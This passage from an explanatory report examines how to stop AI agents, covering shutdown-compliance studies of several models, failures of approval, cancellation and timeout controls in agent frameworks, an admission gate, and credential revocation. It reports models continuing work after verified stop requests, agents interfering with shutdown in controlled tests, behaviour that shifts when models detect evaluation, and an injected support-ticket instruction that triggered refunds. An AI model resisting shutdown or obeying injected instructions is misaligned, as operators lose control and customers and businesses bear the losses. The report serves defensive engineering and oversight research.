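Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the design. Once the interceptor ends the loop, the model gets no further turn, so it stops whether or not it would have followed an instruction to stop. The runs tested the engineering. They showed that the code handled the way six real models issue tool calls, including several at once, and that ordinary output never triggered it in 60 runs where no halt was issued.

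The guarantee covers one loop in a harness that the operator controls. In the shop, it would not cover the nightly job, refunds already with the payment provider, or any helper agent whose own loop had no interceptor. Because the interceptor checks for the halt in tool results, a command that takes ten minutes could delay the stop by ten minutes. The guarantee also assumes that the harness works as intended, but harnesses have faults too.

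If an agent reads the stop signal from tool results, a malicious server could also send that signal to manipulate the agent, as Munirathinam notes. In the shop, a customer who knew the format could put the halt line in a complaint and stop the refunds agent for everybody. Sending the order straight to the harness, through a control that only staff can use, avoids both forged stops and the wait for a tool result.

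### Results from newer models

Newer models have replaced the ones in Munirathinam's halt tests. In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tested seven newer models for *ShutdownMod* (2026). They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at ten points, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what the model did next. The recordings came from two collections of test problems, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from SWE-chat, a set of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They used six wordings of the request, for a total of 63,000 tests.

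Each request also carried a digital signature, and the harness let the models check who had sent it by verifying the signature against the trusted operator's key before deciding whether to comply. Under these conditions, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests on all three.

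Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the two sets of test problems with a stop request that was just text, without the signature. The models kept working in about 12% of roughly 4,200 tests. In 77% of those failures, the agent carried on with its task without postponing or refusing the stop, so a supervisor watching only for refusals would have missed most of them.

They also hid false stop requests in files and database results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The right response to these requests was to keep working.

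| Model | Kept working after a genuine request it could verify | Kept working after a genuine request it could not verify | Stopped by a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
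| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that readily obeys its operator also tends to obey impostors if it cannot verify who is asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly everyone. Fable 5 was hard to fool but kept working after almost a quarter of the genuine requests. When it could check the signature, it stopped after every genuine request. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable doubt about who is asking. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses in the main tests described the request as suspicious, though few of the models that objected on these grounds used the check available to them.

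On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the harness had confirmed the signature, so doubt about whether the order was genuine doesn't explain them. In about a quarter of the failures there, the model put the task first. In another 18.5%, it agreed to stop but chose the response for postponing, which may have been a misunderstanding. These are the reasons the models gave, and Biyani and colleagues caution that they don't establish what caused the behaviour.

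The wording of the request mattered too. One version warned that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to read and write, and told it to stop immediately. Kimi K3 responded by writing that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the main tests, the models complied most often when told that the task had been cancelled, perhaps because that leaves nothing to finish. A supervisor who has to stop an agent by message would do better to say that the task is cancelled than to mention a limit.

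These results are much better than GPT-4o's, but the two studies differ in more than the age of the models. In the main tests, Biyani and colleagues told the models beforehand what a stop request would look like and how to answer it. They also blocked the commands that the models proposed, so when a model chose to stop, it gave the right answer but no running process ended. The tests may also have been easy to recognise, and models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. Two other AI models, asked to judge whether the transcripts came from an evaluation, gave the two sets of test problems average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. The real developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of ordinary use.

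The agents in the recordings were also doing ordinary work. A supervisor uses an emergency stop when an agent is already misbehaving, perhaps because it has lost an instruction or because an attacker has planted one. A low failure rate among agents that are working normally may not apply to agents in that state. Biyani and colleagues make the related point that models that acquired harmful goals in training may resist more strongly. Some models also interfere with shutdown in controlled tests. Financial Express reports a September 2026 study in which this happened in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

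### Asking first

A cooperative stop can still be useful. An enforced stop that falls between a payment and the order's update can lead to a second payment, and the model may be the only part of the system with information about the unfinished task. Under the specification for Munirathinam's halt notice, the agent should take only the smallest step needed to leave things safe, then report what it did and why it stopped. Each notice also has its own number, so a log can show which agent received a request to stop and when.

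A grace period gives a faulty agent more time to act. If the agent is paying out 600 euros an hour in false refunds, a 30-second grace period costs about 5 euros, much less than a duplicate refund of 40 euros. The shop can avoid that loss by first disabling the payment tool, so that the agent can only update orders and write its report. If an agent is sending customer records to a stranger, 30 seconds could be enough to do most of the damage, and nobody can recall the records. In that case, and whenever an attacker may be in control, the operator should stop the agent without asking it first. Asking also warns the agent, which is a drawback if it might interfere with the stop.

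The benefit is less certain than the drawback. Munirathinam recorded whether agents stopped, but not whether the ones that stopped left their work in a safe state, and the agents that Biyani and colleagues tested could not carry out any closing steps. People also need to check the agent's report against records the agent can't change, because even an honest report may be wrong. Perez also warns that an AI system can manipulate the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it.

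A request to stop needs a deadline that the agent cannot extend. For example, a supervisor's stop button could disable the agent's payment tool, ask the agent to finish its records, and have the harness end the run after 30 seconds whether or not the agent has replied.

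## Why do actions go through after the software reports a stop?

An enforced stop still depends on the harness's code. Many developers take part of that code from a framework, including the controls that pause a run until someone approves an action, cancel a run, or set a time limit. In work published in July 2026, Khan tested these controls in six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. None met all the conditions that applied to it.

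Khan wrote small workflows with a fixed sequence of steps and ran them on the real frameworks without an AI model. The tests recorded which actions happened, when, and what the framework reported. A model might have behaved differently from one run to the next, so leaving it out meant that any failure came from the framework. Each result was the same in at least three computing environments.

Khan held the frameworks to four conditions:

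- While an approval is pending, no action that should wait for it happens.
- An action that a person has rejected never happens.
- Resuming a paused run never repeats an action that has already happened.
- After the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, the run has no further side effects.

### A parallel action during the approval pause

Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund a 400-euro coffee machine and the 15-euro delivery fee. The workflow handles the two refunds on separate branches that start at the same time. The branch for the coffee machine has an approval step because the shop wants a person to review large claims.

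| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The workflow starts both branches. |
| 10:00:01 | The coffee machine branch reaches its approval step and waits. |
| 10:00:01 | The delivery branch pays 15 euros. |
| 10:00:02 | The harness shows the run as paused and asks the supervisor to decide. |
| 10:05:00 | The supervisor recognises a fraudulent claim and rejects it, but the 15 euros have gone. |

The approval step suspends only its own branch. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds, called supersteps. All the steps that are ready run together, and the next round starts when they have finished. A pause takes effect at the end of the round, so the delivery payment goes out before anyone can answer the approval request. A faster supervisor would not prevent this. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action happened in all 20 runs at every length. In a separate demonstration,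 a real web request reached a local server 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

The same failure appeared in frameworks that organise their work differently. LlamaIndex Workflows passes events between steps, Microsoft Agent Framework sends messages to several steps at once, and OpenAI Agents SDK runs several tool calls from one model reply in parallel. In each, the approval requirement held back one action while another went ahead.

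To check that the failure did not depend on a few hand-made examples, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph. Each workflow was a branching tree of three to eight steps. One step was an approval, one to three were actions with side effects, and the rest were lookups.

| Position of the action | Happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| On another branch, in the same round as the approval | 577 of 577 |
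| On another branch, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval on the same path | 0 of 363 |

An approval step in LangGraph therefore holds back whatever comes after it on the same path. If the shop had placed both refunds after the approval, neither would have gone out. Actions on other branches also waited if their round had not yet begun, but a developer shouldn't rely on that, because removing one step from the delivery branch could move the payment into the same round as the approval.

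### An action that happens twice

When a run pauses to ask a person a question, the answer may take hours, so the framework saves a checkpoint and loads it when the answer arrives. Suppose one step of the refunds workflow pays a customer 10 euros for the inconvenience and then asks a person whether to refund a kettle as well.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The step pays the customer 10 euros. |
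| 11:00:01 | The step asks for approval, and the harness saves a checkpoint. |
| 11:20:00 | The supervisor approves the kettle refund. |
| 11:20:01 | The harness restarts the step from its beginning, which pays another 10 euros. |
| 11:20:02 | The step reaches the approval again, finds the answer and refunds the kettle. |

The duplicate payment occurs because LangGraph resumes at the start of the interrupted step, not at the line where it paused. LangChain, which makes LangGraph, says in its documentation that any code before the approval request runs again. The LangGraph.js documentation has the same warning.

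Khan could run this test on three other frameworks, and none of them repeated the action. OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework save the results of completed work with the paused run, and LlamaIndex Workflows restores the progress of each step. The repetition therefore results from LangGraph's design.

A LangGraph developer can avoid it too by putting the payment and the approval in separate steps. In the random workflows, the step containing the approval ran again in all 1,000 cases, but each completed action happened only once because it was in its own step. In the forum post *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer says splitting steps feels like "ceremony forced by the runtime" and wants a supported way for a step to detect that it is resuming.

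A crash can also make an agent repeat an action. Under one setting, LangGraph saves a completed step's results and the next checkpoint through a shared pool of threads, without ensuring which it saves first. Khan found that a crash at the same point could repeat an action on one machine but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate action after Khan reported it.

### An action that outlives the run

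Cancellations and timeouts fail in much the same way. In the next example, the payment tool takes 12 seconds to complete a 60-euro refund.

| Seconds from start | Cancelled run | Timed-out run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The harness starts the payment tool. | The harness starts the payment tool with a limit of 10 seconds. |
| 10 | The supervisor cancels, and the harness reports "cancelled". | The limit expires, and the harness reports a timeout. |
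| 12 | The tool captures the payment. | The tool captures the payment. |
| 15 | The supervisor tells the customer that no refund went out. | The agent tries again and may pay another 60 euros. |

Whether the payment goes through depends on how the developer wrote the tool. A blocking tool occupies its thread, the sequence of instructions it runs in, until it finishes, so the harness gives it a separate thread to keep the rest of the program responsive. Python has no safe way to end a thread from outside, so when the supervisor cancels, the harness stops waiting for the thread and reports the cancellation, while the thread continues making the payment.

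An asynchronous tool instead returns control to the harness whenever it waits, for example for a reply from the payment provider, and Python can deliver a cancellation at those points. In Khan's tests, three of the Python frameworks cancelled an asynchronous tool cleanly but let an otherwise identical tool finish when it ran in a thread. The supervisor pressing Cancel can't tell which kind of tool the developer chose.

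JavaScript doesn't offer the same protection. Its asynchronous code uses promises, which stand for results that will arrive later. A program cannot interrupt a promise from outside. It can only send the code an abort signal, which has no effect unless the code checks for it. LangGraph.js acknowledged the signal, but the action still went through afterwards.

Even a clean cancellation in Python cannot call back a request that the payment provider is already processing. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* warns developers not to treat a missing local record as proof that an action did not happen.

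### Results for the six frameworks

The table shows Khan's results by framework. It has no column for the second condition, that a rejected action never happens, because that condition failed wherever a parallel action ran during the pause. The action had already happened by the time anyone could reject it.

| Framework | Parallel action during approval | Repeated on resume | Finished after cancellation | Finished after timeout |
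|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes in a thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes in a thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes in a thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes in a thread, no if asynchronous | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step to test | Not tested | Yes | No, but the timeout report came late |

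CrewAI asked for human feedback only after a tool had run, so Khan left it out of the approval results. Its timeout was also unusual, because the framework waited for the tool to finish before reporting that time had run out. The caller therefore had to wait past the limit, and the action had already happened when the report arrived. This satisfies the fourth condition as written, because nothing happens after the report, but someone who reads "timed out" and assumes that the refund failed would be wrong.

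The OpenAI Agents SDK avoided the timeout problem partly by rejecting time limits on blocking tools. If a developer sets one, the framework raises an error before the agent starts. This is inconvenient, but much better than a time limit that doesn't stop a payment from going through.

Neither LangGraph nor Microsoft Agent Framework had a built-in time limit for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. Their timeout results therefore show what happens when a developer adds such a deadline, not how a built-in control failed.

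Khan ranks the approval failures as the most serious because they defeat the purpose of asking a person before an irreversible action. The harm from a repeated action depends on whether the tool recognises duplicates. A late cancellation or timeout usually lets through a single action that was already under way, but this could still be the most damaging failure for the shop if the action is a large payment or an export of customer records.

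### How often real models trigger the approval failure

Actions can run in parallel because a developer built parallel branches into the workflow or because a model requested several tool calls in one reply. Khan measured how often five models made several calls in one reply, using ten tasks written for the purpose. Each task included one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools, and each model attempted each task 100 times.

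GPT-4o combined the consequential call with a lookup in 14% of the runs in which it made that call, and in 75% on one clean-up task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek models almost never did when Khan reached them through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. But they also made harmless lookups one at a time there, so their results don't show that they were being cautious about dangerous actions. Through a different provider, Llama 3.3 70B combined the calls in 8% of runs, and in 90% on the clean-up task. When reached through their own companies' services, newer Gemini models did so in 2% of runs and newer DeepSeek models in none.

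Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and used the three tasks most likely to produce combined calls.

| Model | Runs in which the action happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Whenever a model combined the calls, the action went through before anyone could decide. GPT-4o produced similar results on LlamaIndex Workflows (121 leaks in 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 leaks).

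The live runs confirm that the failure occurs with real models and frameworks, but no part of the study measured how often a refund would go through without approval in a working company. Khan chose tasks that encouraged combined calls. The workflow also put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the approval had been on the consequential action itself, only the harmless lookups would have run alongside it. Khan accepts that, once a model had combined the calls, the leak was close to what the earlier tests predicted.

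On more ordinary tasks, the models mostly made changes one at a time. Khan recorded 431 replies with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark other researchers built to simulate customer service for a shop and an airline. About one reply in seven contained several calls, but those calls were nearly always lookups. In 71 replies, the model requested at least one consequential change, and none of those replies also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 replies that requested changes, and Claude never did.

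This habit gives the shop some protection, but the habit depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five kinds of task that each required two independent changes, such as merging code and announcing it, the model requested both changes together in all 500 runs. Tasks with more than one change are also fairly common on τ-bench, where the reference solutions for 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks contain at least two.

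A refund and the email announcing it are one such pair. Suppose the shop requires approval for the refund but not for the email. If the agent requests both together, the customer may read that the money is on its way while the supervisor is still deciding. If the supervisor then refuses, the payment control has worked, but the shop still has to explain to the customer why the refund never came.

An attacker can also make combined calls more likely. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and ran four models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund together with lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 refunds went through during the approval pause, and the approval was again on another branch of the workflow. The rates will differ for newer models, but LangGraph's schedule doesn't depend on which model requested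 the refund.

### Failures that users reported

Khan searched the public issue trackers of the six frameworks and found 13 incidents that directly involved these controls, all in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six were about repeated work on resuming, five about parallel approvals, and two about cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, part of a LangGraph workflow did not stop when it received the order. In the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout. LlamaIndex had passed Khan's timeout test, so a pass covers only the configuration tested.

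Thirteen is a lower bound because many users never report a fault, and some won't realise one occurred, particularly if they assume an action happened after their decision rather than before it. LangGraph is probably overrepresented because it has the largest tracker. A failure rate can't be calculated from these reports because the number of runs is unknown.

The evidence is weakest for the failure that Khan considers most serious. The five reports about parallel approvals describe frameworks that mishandled several questions pending at once. No user in these reports says that an action went through while they were deciding. Khan's tests show that this can happen, but the public reports don't show that it has harmed anyone.

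### A system built to survive crashes

One possible response is to run agents on a durable execution engine, which logs each completed step so that a program can resume after a crash without repeating work. Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, a well-known engine of this type.

Temporal handled resuming correctly. It did not repeat a test action that had completed before an approval, even after Khan shut down the program running the workflow and made a new program replay the workflow's entire history. The other failures remained. A parallel action ran during the approval pause, and an action that exceeded its time limit completed after the caller had seen the timeout.

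Temporal delivers a cancellation to a running task in response to the task's heartbeats, the regular signals that show it is still working. A blocking task that sent no heartbeats completed its action after the cancellation had reached the caller, while the same task with heartbeats received the cancellation and stopped in time. Developers using Temporal therefore need to add heartbeats to any long action that people may want to cancel.

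Khan doesn't treat these results as contradicting Temporal's documentation, because it describes cancellation as cooperative and never suggests that one branch's approval pauses the others. Khan tested Temporal without its LangGraph plugin, which is described in Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, so the results may not apply to the two systems together.

### What did the frameworks promise?

Developers of the other frameworks could make the same defence, that Khan tested for behaviour they never promised. Parallel branches exist so that work can continue on one while another waits. If every approval froze the whole workflow, a customer with a simple question might wait hours for a decision about another customer's coffee machine.

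Khan replies that branches don't generally need to block each other, as long as the action that needs approval waits for it. Khan argues that the controls' names and documentation lead people to expect this, and found only one framework whose documentation stated how its behaviour differed. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say which failures are bugs and which are deliberate.

The reply is only partly convincing for approvals. In the random workflows, every action placed after the approval waited for it. The actions that went through without waiting were on other branches, and a framework cannot detect that a developer meant an approval on one branch to cover a payment on another. But the interface could make this limit clear by showing the more accurate "Waiting for approval of the coffee machine refund" instead of "paused" while other branches can still act.

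The defence is weaker for cancellation, because "cancelled" gives a supervisor good reason to believe that the run will do nothing more. Some protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other state explicitly that work may continue after a cancellation. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares stop controls, including those in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Under the protocol's specification, the recipient of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

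Khan argues that a framework needs an admission gate, a component that checks each action before it happens, to run actions in parallel and still pause reliably for approval. The alternative is to make the other actions wait, which gives up the benefit of parallelism.

### Changes since the tests

LangGraph has changed several times since version 1.2.7, which Khan used for the live runs. According to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.2.20 of 5 November gave each approval request within a step its own identifier and added a strict mode that refuses answers to outdated requests. These changes address confusion between several pending approvals, which some users reported. Releasebot's notes on the releases from 3 to 20 November don't mention holding back actions on other branches during a pause.

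LangChain's ready-made approval component can now pause separately for each tool call that needs approval, which makes it easier to approve one refund and reject another. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents, but the default is still the older mode, which groups the requests. LangChain doesn't promise in its announcement that calls which need no approval will also wait, so the premature email to the customer could still go out.

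LangGraph had already added time limits for individual steps in Python before Khan's tests. LangChain's *Changelog* (2026) lists them under version 1.2.0, released in May. LangGraph accepts these limits only on asynchronous steps and rejects them on blocking ones before the workflow starts, much as OpenAI Agents SDK does for tools. Khan's deadline covered a whole run, so the result doesn't show how well the step limits work.

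However, work can continue after a step's time limit expires. The documentation advises developers who need to call a blocking tool to move it to a separate thread inside an asynchronous step. LangGraph will then accept the time limit, but when the limit expires, LangGraph stops waiting for the thread without ending it, so a slow payment could still go through. LangChain's *TimeoutPolicy* also notes that a limit cannot take effect while blocking code prevents the harness from regaining control, so a step containing such code may run well past its deadline.

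The May release also added what LangChain calls graceful shutdown, which lets a program ask a run to stop after the current round and save a checkpoint. This is useful for maintenance because the run can continue later, but it is a poor emergency stop for the refunds agent because every payment in the current round goes out before the run stops.

Zhan and colleagues compared three of the six frameworks more recently, examining the documentation and released software for LangGraph 1.2.16, OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 and CrewAI 1.15.28. They found that OpenAI Agents SDK cancels an asynchronous tool the next time the tool waits but does not stop a blocking one, which matches Khan's result. Cancelling in LangGraph ends the program doing the run's work, though a tool call may already have started. CrewAI still has no control for stopping or cancelling a run, but it lets developers run a check before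 each tool call, which they could use to ask for approval. If the check fails with an unexpected error, CrewAI may let the call proceed.

Zhan and colleagues did not repeat Khan's tests, and their comparison leaves out LlamaIndex Workflows and Microsoft Agent Framework. A company that uses any of the six frameworks therefore needs to test its own version, preferably with the same kinds of tools its agent uses. A test with an asynchronous tool could pass even if the agent's real payment tool runs in a thread and would finish the payment after cancellation.

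## How can actions already under way be blocked, cancelled or reversed?

A refund could be stopped when the harness sends the request, when the payment provider checks the key sent with it, or when the provider later captures the money. The shop can also put an admission gate between its tools and the outside world. Controls near the harness, which the shop can build itself, cannot stop a request that has already left, but the provider's controls can, if it offers any.

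### Ending the process

Killing the harness's process prevents every request it has not yet sent. On Linux and similar systems, an operator can send a termination signal, which gives the program time to finish a write before it closes, but the program can ignore this signal. A kill signal makes the operating system end the program at once. Operators commonly send the termination signal, wait a few seconds, and then kill whatever is still running.

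Suspending the process is riskier than it looks, because the program continues from where it stopped if anyone resumes it. Its next instruction might be to send a refund it had prepared an hour earlier.

Munirathinam names killing the process, revoking credentials and cutting the network as the measures that work on an agent that ignores requests, but did not test them. These measures are also hard to limit to a single action. A supervisor may want to hold one refund for a decision without ending the whole run. Frameworks provide approval pauses for this purpose, but the pauses let parallel actions through.

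### Three options for parallel steps

Khan argues that a framework with two common features can deal with those parallel actions in only three ways. The first feature is that the branches of a step can run at the same time, each producing its side effects independently. The second is that an approval request suspends only its own branch, and nobody can answer it until the framework returns control to the program that called it.

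In the coffee machine example, the 15-euro delivery payment can therefore reach its commit point before the supervisor answers. If nothing delays the payment, it goes through before the supervisor decides. If the framework's own schedule delays it, the schedule must also delay every other branch with side effects, and those branches no longer run in parallel. The only other option is for a component outside the schedule to hold the payment until a decision arrives.

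| Option | The 15-euro delivery refund | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run in sequence | Waits until the supervisor has decided about the coffee machine | Every branch with side effects waits for every approval in the step |
| Let some effects leak | Goes out during the pause | The supervisor's decision comes too late for it |
| Use a gate | Goes to the gate, which holds it | Every side effect has to pass through the gate |

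The argument shows that a system needs a gate to run side effects in parallel and still pause reliably, but not where the gate should be. Khan accepts that it could be built into a framework, but places it outside for practical reasons. A company may use several frameworks, each of which would need its own fix, and a later version of a framework could undo its fix. These reasons are good for a company with many agents, but weaker for one that uses a single framework whose developers respond quickly.

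### How SoundGate works

Khan built such a gate, called SoundGate, which runs as a separate program. Each tool gets a wrapper of about 20 lines of code that sends the gate a description of the intended action and carries out the action only if the gate returns "release". The description includes the run the action belongs to, a key that names the action, such as "refund:5518", and a flag showing whether the action needs a person's approval. The gate then applies four rules.

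| Rule | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Hold until decided | A refund marked as needing approval waits until someone decides. |
| A rejection is final | If the agent submits a rejected refund again, the gate refuses it again. |
| Release only once | After "refund:5518" has been released, a restarted step in the same run cannot pay it a second time. |
| A cancelled run stays closed | The gate refuses everything further from the run, even from a thread that is still working, and drops whatever it was holding. |

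A hold affects only the action that was submitted. The agent can go on reading orders while the coffee machine refund waits.

The first rule holds only actions marked as needing approval, because SoundGate doesn't track whether the framework has paused. If the developer marks the coffee machine refund but not the delivery fee, the gate releases the delivery fee during the pause, just as the framework did. So the shop has to mark every action that should wait.

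A wrapper that generates a new key for each attempt defeats the third rule, because the gate then treats each attempt as a new refund. If two different refunds have the same key, the gate refuses the second, which is a nuisance but at least visible. Khan recommends basing keys on the action itself or on its exact arguments, so that a restarted step produces the same key.

Cancelling a run stops only the actions submitted under that run's number. If the nightly job submits queued refunds under its own run number, cancelling the agent's run won't stop them. The queue therefore has to store the number of the run that approved each refund, and the job has to pass that number to the gate.

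### What the tests of SoundGate found

Khan repeated the live runs in which models had triggered the approval failure, this time routing every side effect through SoundGate. None of the 1,200 runs leaked an action, compared with 215 of 1,200 without the gate. In scripted tests, the gate also blocked the failures on all six frameworks.

The zero follows largely from the design, as it did with Munirathinam's interceptor, because the wrapper acts only after a release. It was less certain that the wrapper would fit real frameworks and that the gate's own code was correct, and the runs tested both. During development, random testing found that resubmitting a held action with its approval mark removed released it and left the old entry waiting, so a later approval would have released it again. After fixing this and a second fault, Khan used software to check all of the almost 75 million reachable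 states of a small model of the gate and found no violation. The model and the real code also produced the same results in 12 million random operations.

A gate could also block legitimate work. To measure this, Khan ran 20 simulated customer-service conversations with the gate and 20 without it, and had a program approve every change immediately. The gate released all 20 changes the agent submitted. The median delay was 1.1 milliseconds per change, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. Saving each decision to disk before answering, so that the gate keeps a record of releases and cancellations after a crash, raises the delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. Twenty conversations are too few to rule out a small loss of quality, and the test leaves out the time a real supervisor would take to decide.

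If the gate is unreachable, the wrapper does not act. This is the safe choice for refunds, but an outage of the gate then stops every agent that depends on it.

### No action may bypass the gate

All of these results hold only if every side effect passes through the gate. If a developer adds a voucher tool and forgets the wrapper, the agent can issue vouchers without passing through the gate, and the supervisor will get no warning. A model may also request a tool that doesn't exist, as one model in Khan's study did in 117 of 1,000 runs. If the harness sends such requests to a general-purpose handler that tries to carry them out anyway, that handler needs a wrapper too.

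A program can search the code for unwrapped tools, but it will miss calls inside other companies' software. The operating system offers stronger protection. Khan used two Linux features to restrict a tool's process to one network address, the gate's. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect elsewhere, so the developer finds the mistake before an attacker does. Network limits don't cover files or messages between programs on the same machine, so Khan added further restrictions for those. With these in place, a test tool could not get out through any of the three routes tried, all of which had worked without them.

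A tool confined in this way can't reach the payment provider either, so something on the gate's side, such as a proxy that forwards approved calls, has to make the payment after the release. Khan suggests putting the gate in that position for tools that use the Model Context Protocol.

Even a gate that every action must pass through cannot stop an action it has already released. If the supervisor cancels the run one second after the gate lets a refund through, the provider already has the request.

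### How long a revoked credential keeps working

The service that receives a request checks the agent's credential, so revoking the credential can stop requests that never passed through the gate. How soon revocation takes effect depends on how the service checks. Some services look up every credential in a central list, or in a copy of the list that they refresh every few seconds. Others accept a signed token that states its own expiry time. They can verify the signature without contacting the issuing server, so the check is fast and works even when that server is down. But these services won't learn of a revocation and will accept the token until it expires.

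Suppose that in the January rush the refunds agent and its helpers make 20 calls a second. Sixteen go through a gateway that checks for revoked credentials every 5 seconds. The other four go to a voucher service, which accepts a token for 15 minutes after it is issued. Each of those calls gives a customer a 5-euro voucher. Another 400 emails are already queued at the email provider, which offers no way to withdraw them. The table shows the most that can still get through after the supervisor revokes the agent's credentials.

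| Route | Calls per second | Longest time until refusal | After revocation alone | If all processes also die after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 16 | 5 seconds | 80 | 80 |
| Voucher service | 4 | 900 seconds | 3,600 | 40 |
| Emails already queued | None new | Never refused | 400 | 400 |
| Total | | | 4,080 | 520 |

For each route, the number of late calls is at most r × min(d, k), where r is the number of calls per second, d is the time until the service refuses them, and k is the time until the last process is dead. The total is the sum over all routes plus any actions already queued elsewhere. The voucher service could issue 3,600 vouchers worth 18,000 euros after the revocation, but only 40 vouchers worth 200 euros if the processes die within 10 seconds. Killing the processes makes no difference at the gateway, which is already refusing calls by then, or to the emails.

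These figures are upper limits, provided the agent doesn't speed up. They assume that the gateway made its check just before the revocation and that the agent had just received a new token. If the order comes at a random moment, revocation alone lets through half as many calls on average on each of those two routes. Because a faulty agent might speed up, the voucher service should limit how many vouchers one agent can issue per minute.

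Cutting the life of the voucher token to one minute would prevent up to 3,360 calls if nobody managed to kill the processes, while having the gateway check every second instead of every five would prevent at most 64. SC Magazine UK reports that the NCSC's August guidance recommends short-lived credentials for each agent. However, shorter token lives mean that healthy agents have to renew more often and stop sooner when the issuing server fails. The issuer must also refuse renewals after a revocation, or the agent will get a new token.

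If the kill switch misses a helper that has a copy of the voucher token, that helper can keep issuing vouchers for the full 15 minutes.

### Refusing late orders from a stopped run

A valid request can also arrive long after the program sent it. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds. Programs can freeze for minutes too, for instance while they free unused memory, and then resume without detecting the delay.

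A fencing token is a number that lets the receiver refuse requests from a program whose permission has run out. The number goes up each time a program receives permission to work on something, and the program attaches it to every write. In Kleppmann's example, one program gets permission with the number 33 and then freezes. Its permission runs out, and a second program gets the number 34 and writes to the storage server. When the first program resumes and sends its write, the server refuses it because it has already processed a write numbered 34.

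For this scheme to work as a kill switch, the Stop button itself has to send the number 34 to every receiver. The server rejects 33 only once it has received a higher number, and after an emergency stop there may be no second program to send one. Once the shop's order database received 34, it would reject any message the stopped run had sent with 33, even one that spent 90 seconds in the network. SoundGate's rule for cancelled runs is similar, but it acts before the action leaves the shop, so it can't block a write that it released just before the stop.

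The receiver has to do the checking, so the shop can add the check to its own database but not to the payment provider's systems.

A lease is a permission that expires unless someone renews it, so the shop can stop an agent it can't reach by not renewing its lease. The agent also loses its permission if the supervising program crashes. If the gateway requires a current 30-second lease and the agent makes 16 calls a second, up to 480 calls could pass after the last renewal. A lease is therefore slower than revocation in this example, but it works even when the revocation order doesn't arrive.

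A lease gives little protection if only the agent's own software checks it. Suppose the harness checks its lease one second before the lease expires, finds it valid, and then freezes for a minute. When the harness resumes, it sends the refund even though the lease has expired. Kleppmann notes that another check just before the write doesn't help, because the program can freeze between that check and the write. The etcd project, which makes a data store that many companies use to coordinate their servers, publishes two small programs that reproduce this fault and show how a receiver can fix it by checking the number on each request.

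### Cancelling at the receiving service

After the payment provider accepts a request, the shop can ask the provider to cancel it. If the agent reaches the provider through the Model Context Protocol, the protocol's rules give the server (the program that offers the tool) considerable freedom in how it handles the cancellation request.

Under the Model Context Protocol's cancellation rules, a server should stop work on a cancelled request, but it may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has finished it or can't cancel it. Over the web, the harness cancels a request by closing the connection on which it is waiting for the answer, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. Killing the harness therefore also cancels its open web requests, provided the server follows the rules and notices the disconnection in time. If the server is a program on the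 same machine that exchanges text directly with the harness, the harness has to send a separate cancellation message, which it can't do after it has been killed.

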